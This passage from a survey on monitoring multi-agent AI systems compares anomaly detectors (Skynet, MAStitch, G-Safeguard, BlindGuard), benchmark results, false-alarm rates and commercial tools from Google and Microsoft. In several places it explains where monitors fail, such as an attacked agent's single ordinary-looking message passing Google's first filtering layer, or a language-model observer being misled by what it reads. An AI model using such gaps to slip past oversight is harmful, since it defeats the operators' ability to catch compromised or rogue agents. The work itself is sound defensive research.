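Skynet would probably miss the overspent budget even though it examines the whole run, because its labels record that an agent placed an order but not the amount. Three orders of 400 would produce the same graph as three orders of 300, so the total variation distance between the two graphs would be zero.

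### Finding the module to stop

An alarm for the whole system doesn't identify which module to stop, which is an argument for watching single modules. If the alarm concerns the six agents discussing planets, isolating one at random would remove the attacked agent one time in six. Stopping all six would contain the attack, but every false alarm would then halt the whole system. At the measured rates, that would happen in about 9 of every 1,000 sound runs with Skynet and 267 with LumiMAS before any filtering.

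Some work on whole systems separates detecting a problem from finding the agent responsible. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) tests whether any agents in a group colluded, without identifying which ones. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) starts from a failed run and searches for the responsible agent and the earliest decisive step. Benchmarks now measure this second task directly.

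The reply is strong when one module caused the failure, but weaker when no single module did. Cancelling any one of the three orders would bring the office's spending down to 800. The operator still has to choose which purchase matters least, and an anomaly score for each agent wouldn't help with that.

A detector can also check both individual agents and the whole system. *MAStitch* (Vaknin, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, presented in May 2026) uses a language-model agent to compare each agent's part of the log with that agent's role, task and tools. A global agent then reads these assessments in order and estimates how likely the system is to be compromised. A serious problem in one agent's part or a high overall estimate triggers an alarm, so some alarms point to a particular agent.

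Across six kinds of threat, MAStitch averaged 90% accuracy, with a false positive rate of 7.8%. LumiMAS averaged 72% accuracy in the same tests. However, Vaknin and colleagues did not test MAStitch without its global agent, so the results don't show how much the wider view contributed.

### Relying on a central observer

A central observer needs access to every agent's activity, often including private prompts, memories and tool results. A company may be able to provide this access for its own agents, but this is harder when other companies run some of the agents in the system. For those cases, Zhang and colleagues assume that the outside service can supply records whose accuracy the operator can verify. Storing all this data in one place also gives attackers an attractive target.

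The observer can fail too. Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can't tamper with their detector or its records, and He and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised their overseeing agent. Even without tampering, an observer built on a language model can make things up or be misled by the text it reads, as both Vaknin and colleagues and He and colleagues acknowledge. If every agent depends on the same observer, its mistakes affect the whole group.

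Long runs cause practical difficulties. MAStitch took about 13 seconds and 60,000 tokens per log on average, and it has to cut logs that are too long for its underlying model. Cutting them could remove early evidence that the observer needs to connect with a much later event.

These objections apply mainly to observers designed to understand everything. A program that adds up the three purchasing agents' orders needs only three numbers, and no message can change its finding that 1,200 is over budget. An operator can put this check in the payment system and refuse the order that would exceed the limit, without first deciding which agent is anomalous. But someone has to know in advance that the total matters, so the operator would still need a broader detector for unforeseen failures.

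## How the approaches compare in tests and in use

Most results so far come from the people who built each detector, who also chose the attacks and the detectors to compare it with. Other researchers have begun to test some of the same detectors, with less favourable results. Their tests address whether a module's connections add information, whether a detector can work without labelled attacks, and whether an operator could tolerate the alarms.

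### Do connections add information?

The largest test is MAADBench (September 2026), in which Ma and colleagues compared 25 detection methods on 17,180 labelled actions. The actions come from teams of agents that solve puzzles in a simulated escape room. An observer picks the real clue out of several notes. A solver works out the mathematics or programming problem in the clue, and an item manager uses the answer to change the reading of an instrument such as a thermometer. A planner chooses the order of the puzzles, because solving one can permanently lock another.

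About a fifth of the agents' actions in MAADBench are anomalous, and all of those are unintentional errors or the results of such errors earlier in the chain. Because nobody attacks the agent teams, MAADBench measures something different from the tests of G-Safeguard and its successors.

Some of the methods were not designed for agents. XGBoost and random forests combine many decision trees. DOMINANT and TAM are older detectors for graphs of any kind. DOMINANT reconstructs the graph and flags the parts it reconstructs badly, while TAM is based on the assumption that normal points resemble their neighbours. The researchers also prompted Gemma 4, an open-weight language model from Google, for a direct verdict. The table gives each method's AUROC for all actions together and its average AUROC when ranking only actions of the same kind, such as one tool call against another.

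| Method | Training | Uses a graph | All actions | Same kind of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | All labels | No | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Random forest | All labels | No | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| G-Safeguard | All labels | Yes | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| DeepSAD | A few labelled errors | No | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| G-Safeguard | A few labelled errors | Yes | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DOMINANT | Normal data only | Yes | 0.70 | 0.45 |
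| One-class SVM | Normal data only | No | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| TAM | Normal data only | Yes | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| BlindGuard | Normal data only | Yes | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | None | No | 0.59 | 0.64 |

With full labels, XGBoost on ordinary features beat G-Safeguard, which uses the connections between agents, by 0.88 to 0.83. XGBoost's features include running times, token counts and a vector made from everything the team has written up to the action being checked. It therefore receives the earlier agents' messages and lacks only an explicit record of who wrote to whom. That record hardly varies in MAADBench, because every puzzle follows much the same sequence of steps, so it gives a detector little information about any one run. The result would be stronger evidence against graph detectors if it came from groups whose connections differed.

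G-Safeguard may compare better with XGBoost on late steps, which depend on what earlier agents got right. It scored 0.78 to XGBoost's 0.72 on tool calls, and the two tied at 0.79 on the final change to the instrument. On finding the clue, which comes early in a puzzle, G-Safeguard scored 0.65 to XGBoost's 0.89. The evidence is weak because the lead on tool calls is about as large as the variation between test splits.

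The kind of action explains a lot of these scores. About 43% of the final changes to an instrument were wrong, compared with 0.5% of the checks on whether a puzzle was solved. If the seven kinds of action were equally common, a detector that used only the kind of action and its usual error rate would have an AUROC of about 0.79. DOMINANT's score falls from 0.70 to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, when the comparison is limited to actions of the same kind. It had probably picked up which kinds of action are error-prone, which an operator could look up in a table of error rates.

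BlindGuard also did worse than guessing at detecting honest errors, although it scored between 0.60 and 0.94 in its developers' tests under attack. It looks for messages that differ from the rest of the group's, and in a team of specialists such differences are a poor sign of honest error. The result isn't quite a failure at its intended task, since an operator who wants to catch only attacks might prefer a detector that ignores honest errors. However, it is hard to explain why BlindGuard tended to rate those errors as less suspicious than correct work.

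On CatchBench, the benchmark that tests detectors before, during and after a run, graph-based detectors also scored about the same as simpler methods. Zhao and colleagues adapted G-Safeguard to judge whether a finished run had failed. On 376 software-engineering runs, it averaged 0.824, while a linear model with hand-built features averaged 0.819, a difference well within the noise. Among methods that use no labels, the graph-based GUARDIAN scored 0.767, and a general outlier detector that ignores the graph scored 0.765. Zhou and colleagues had credited GUARDIAN with "unparalleled precision", but the version adapted for CatchBench omits two parts of their method. The graphs in CatchBench link the steps of a run rather than the agents, so these results apply to the structure of the work, not to communication between agents.

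Zhao and colleagues also found that run length can make other features look more useful than they are, a problem that could affect other studies. In the software data, failed runs tend to be shorter. Adding features that describe how steps depend on one another raised AUROC by 0.147 when the model treated run length as a straight-line effect, but changed it by −0.005 when the effect of length could follow a flexible curve. This suggests the features had mostly been a proxy for length. On 660 customer-service runs, where length matters less, the same features added about 0.045 with either model, so the dependencies between steps may provide a little information beyond length.

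In April 2026, Mateo-Torrejón and Sánchez-Macián released GAMMAF, which Zhao and colleagues cite as a common framework for testing graph-based monitors on groups of agents under attack. It covers several detectors, including XG-Guard. A shared set of attacks makes it easier to rank graph detectors fairly, but comparing them only with one another can't show whether using a graph helps.

That gap is common. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 44 evaluations and benchmarks of multi-agent security and listed isolating the effects of interaction as an open problem. They call for counterfactual tests, in which researchers change one factor and keep everything else the same.

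A suitable test would train the same detector on the same messages three times: with the true communication graph, with a shuffled graph that has the same number of channels, and with no graph. A shuffled graph might show agent 5 listening to agents 1 and 2 instead of agent 4 before it switched to Mercury. If the detector does equally well with the shuffled graph, knowing the true connections doesn't improve detection. The test would need groups whose communication graphs differ in shape from run to run.

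### Can a detector work without labelled attacks?

In MAADBench, the best method with full labels scored 0.88, and the best with no training on the task scored 0.60. Ma and colleagues note that this 0.28 gap is wider than the roughly 0.20 gap in an earlier benchmark on ordinary tabular data. Including DOMINANT, which trains on normal actions, in the second group would shrink the gap to 0.18, but its score is hard to believe for the reason given above.

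A few labels help a lot. DeepSAD and G-Safeguard both reached 0.80 with labels for 5% of the anomalies, or roughly 135 errors. Collecting that many is manageable where errors are common and easy to check, but it costs more elsewhere. Ma and colleagues estimate that human labelling for two earlier benchmarks cost about $9 and $38 per run.

The scores with labels are probably too high because Ma and colleagues randomly divided individual actions, rather than whole runs, between training and testing. Two actions from the same puzzle can therefore end up in different sets, and their vectors will be similar because each includes the team's earlier output. Errors also cluster within puzzles, so a detector could do well partly by matching test actions to a run that contained errors in the training data. Keeping all actions from each puzzle in the same set would remove the problem.

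The same split weakens the evidence that detectors trained on labels are less sensitive to which model the agents run on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. Errors by DeepSeek-R1 were generally the easiest to detect, and those by the GPT models were harder. For the largest version of Gemma, given six examples in its prompt, AUROC varied by nearly 0.38 depending on which model had written the actions. Detectors trained on labels varied much less, but their training data included all five models, so they weren't tested on an unfamiliar one. An operator who upgrades the agents to a new model needs a detector that works on unfamiliar models, and companies release new models every few months.

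Stronger models don't necessarily make fewer errors of every kind. DeepSeek-R1 chose the right puzzle every time but picked the right clue in only 46% of cases. GPT-5.4 picked the right clue in 98% of cases but made the wrong plan in about a third. A detector that has learned where one model tends to fail may therefore miss another model's errors.

Ma and colleagues also examined puzzles in which several actions failed. The table shows the share of errors each method caught, by position in the chain.

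| Method | First error | Middle errors | Last error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, all labels | 38% | 65% | 67% |
| G-Safeguard, all labels | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| DOMINANT, normal data only | 53% | 40% | 2% |
| BlindGuard, normal data only | 4% | 6% | 24% |
| Average of all 25 methods | 29% | 47% | 29% |

They conclude that root causes are hard to detect. On average, the first error was harder to catch than those in the middle, but no harder than the last. At the end of the chain, labels account for most of the difference between methods. XGBoost and G-Safeguard, which are trained on labels, caught about two-thirds of the errors there, while DOMINANT, which is not, caught almost none.

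In the table, G-Safeguard caught the first error about one time in six and the last about two times in three. An operator who isolated flagged agents would therefore mostly cut off agents that had been working from bad input, like agent 5, and leave the source connected.

Two facts limit what this shows. A chain here means any puzzle with more than one failed action, so the first error may not have caused the others. First errors were also at most about four percentage points harder to catch than errors in the same kinds of action elsewhere. Most of the difficulty seems to come from what the early steps involve, such as choosing between two plausible clues, rather than from the fact that they come first.

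The advantage of labels may not carry over to attacks. Labels help when future failures resemble past ones. Honest errors often do, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but an attacker can choose something new. In the BlindGuard tests, G-Safeguard had the advantage against familiar attacks but lost it against a new type. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) reproduces both detectors in a recommendation system built from agents, rather than in the usual question-answering groups. There, BlindGuard moderately reduced the contamination of user agents in most settings. That is better than its result in MAADBench, and it fits the idea that BlindGuard detects attacks more readily than mistakes.

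Researchers could settle the matter by holding out one type of attack and one underlying model. They would train the detector that uses labels on the remaining attacks and models, and the detector that doesn't on normal runs of the held-out model. They would then test both on the held-out attack at the same false positive rate, counting honest errors as normal. They could also measure how many labelled examples of that attack the first detector needs to match the second. If it needs ten, the dispute has little practical importance, because an operator could write ten attacks in an afternoon. If it needs a thousand, detectors without labels are worth having even when they are much less accurate on familiar attacks.

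### Are the alarms usable?

Even a false positive rate of 5%, roughly that of AcMAS, adds up quickly. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the false positive rate. For eight sound modules and f = 5%, that is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34% per round. Over three rounds there are 24 checks, and the chance rises to 71%. To keep it at 1% per task, the detector could wrongly flag only about one sound module in 2,400.

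The checks may not be independent, since an odd question could make all eight agents write unusual messages and the detector could flag them all at once. In the extreme case, where the eight checks in a round always agree, a false alarm would occur in 5% of rounds and 14% of three-round tasks. Fewer tasks would be affected than if the checks were independent, but each affected task would lose all eight agents.

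The other problem is that sound modules usually far outnumber compromised ones. The share of alarms that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of modules that are compromised and r is the share of those that the detector catches. Suppose 10 of 1,000 modules are compromised and the detector catches 90% of them. It raises 9 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones on average, so only about 15% of alarms are right. For half of them to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

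Published tests put attackers in nearly every conversation, which makes a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be if attacks were rare. If every group of eight modules contained one attacked module, about 72% of the detector's alarms would be correct. If only one task in 100 contained such a module, about 2% would be correct.

A single agent whose guard checks 24 steps also has a 71% chance of a false alarm, but false alarms do more harm in a group. A user can ask again if a filter wrongly blocks a chatbot's reply, but when an operator wrongly isolates a module, the other modules lose its work and its corrections for the rest of the task. Over three rounds, such mistakes would reduce eight sound modules to about 6.9 on average. It therefore matters that AcMAS repairs flagged agents instead of removing them.

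A detector for the whole system has an advantage here, because if it scores each run once, a 5% false positive rate disrupts 5% of sound runs rather than 71%. But after an alarm, the operator still has to find the module responsible, which is difficult even with a complete record. In CatchBench, Zhao and colleagues asked language models to name the decisive mistake in 126 failed runs. GPT-5.5 was right 45% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 12% for random guessing.

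Benchmarks with harder cases suggest that it is optimistic to assume a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. XGBoost, the best method in MAADBench, caught about 59% of errors, and about four in ten of its alarms were false. Its published scores imply a false positive rate of about 9%. If 10 of 1,000 modules were compromised, about 6% of the alarms from a detector with those rates would be correct. An operator might get worse results, because Ma and colleagues set the cut-off using the true number of errors in the test data, which nobody knows in practice.

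For methods without labels, errors that caused the team to fail a puzzle were often harder to detect than errors in puzzles the team still solved. An operator using such a detector could spend time on harmless errors and miss the ones that cause failures.

Catching faults as they happen looks even harder. In one CatchBench test, Zhao and colleagues made one step of a real run use an outdated version of a file. At a 5% false positive rate, detectors caught 6% to 12% of these faults. They treat the result only as a diagnostic, since a planted fault can leave traces that a natural one wouldn't, and they had only 82 cases.

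A second detector can greatly reduce false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. Suppose every flagged module goes to another detector that also catches 90% of compromised modules and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. On average, about 8.1 of the 10 compromised modules and 2.5 of the 990 sound ones remain flagged. Then 77% of alarms are right, but about one more compromised module is missed. Two detectors that read the same text will share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

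Detectors still need a trial on ordinary work. An operator could run one on a live system for several weeks without letting it act on its alarms, plant a few attacks at a realistic rate, and have people review every alarm. The main results would be the number of alarms per 1,000 tasks, the share of alarms that reviewers confirm, and the share of planted attacks caught. A second trial, without attacks, would compare how many tasks the system completes with and without automatic isolation. If isolation prevents more work from being completed than attacks would, the operator would do better to send the alarms to a person or repair flagged modules.

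### What companies have deployed

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection is one of the few commercial products aimed directly at this problem. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* that it was in private preview in September 2026. Customers have to apply for access.

According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the service reads logs of agents' reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions. It works in layers:

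1. Statistical checks and small machine-learning models scan the traffic for unusual sessions.
2. A further analysis reads the flagged sessions, decides whether each one is a threat and explains the verdict in plain language.
3. A closer examination covers individual tool calls and their inputs.

Four of its threat categories come from OWASP's list: tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, cascading failures, and rogue agents that abandon their assigned role. A fifth covers excessive use of computing power, tokens or network capacity. The design combines elements of all three research approaches. Checking for an agent that has left its role involves one module, but finding spreading faults or endless retries requires observing more of the system. The overview doesn't mention a communication graph.

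Pogorelec describes an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual, which makes this a good case for anomaly detection. An unusual session still needs a closer look, since the user may simply want the whole catalogue.

Google Cloud's overview gives no detection rate or false positive rate, so its approach can't be compared with the research detectors. The layers are a sensible way to handle false alarms, because the compute-heavy analysis runs on only a fraction of sessions. However, if the first layer passes an anomalous session, the later layers can't catch it. Agent 4's argument for Mercury, a single message of ordinary length with no tool call, could easily pass the first layer.

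The service also analyses sessions after they happen. This avoids slowing the agents down, but an alarm may come too late to prevent the harm. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, reported in November on a separate Google feature in which a judge model can block a tool call before it runs if it breaks a customer's rules. That feature, also in preview, needs someone to write each rule first, such as the spending limit for the purchasing agents.

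Some detectors look specifically for known attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes an existing service that looks for reverse shells, which let an intruder control a machine remotely, and for connections to addresses with a bad record. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists similar rules, including one that detects commands searching for passwords and private keys. These rules are closer to traditional computer security than to anomaly detection, and they would work the same way regardless of the number of agents.

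Other companies sell or recommend related tools. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Exabeam, a security company, had extended its Agent Behavior Analytics to Google's agents, including multi-agent workflows. As advertised, the product uses baselines of normal behaviour and correlates events across agents, much as the research proposes.

Microsoft leaves more of the work to the customer. Its *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection* argues that no generic template can fully capture what is normal for one organisation's agents. It tells security staff to define their own baseline, write queries against their logs and adjust the thresholds by testing on real data. This fits MAADBench's evidence that detection varies with the underlying model and the kind of work.

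Google plans something similar. One of its engineers, quoted by Pogorelec, said customers will be able to describe their own anomalies in ordinary language, combine them with fixed rules and check the results on past traffic. Customers could then count the false alarms a rule would have raised, but they could count the attacks it would have missed only if somebody had already found attacks in that traffic.
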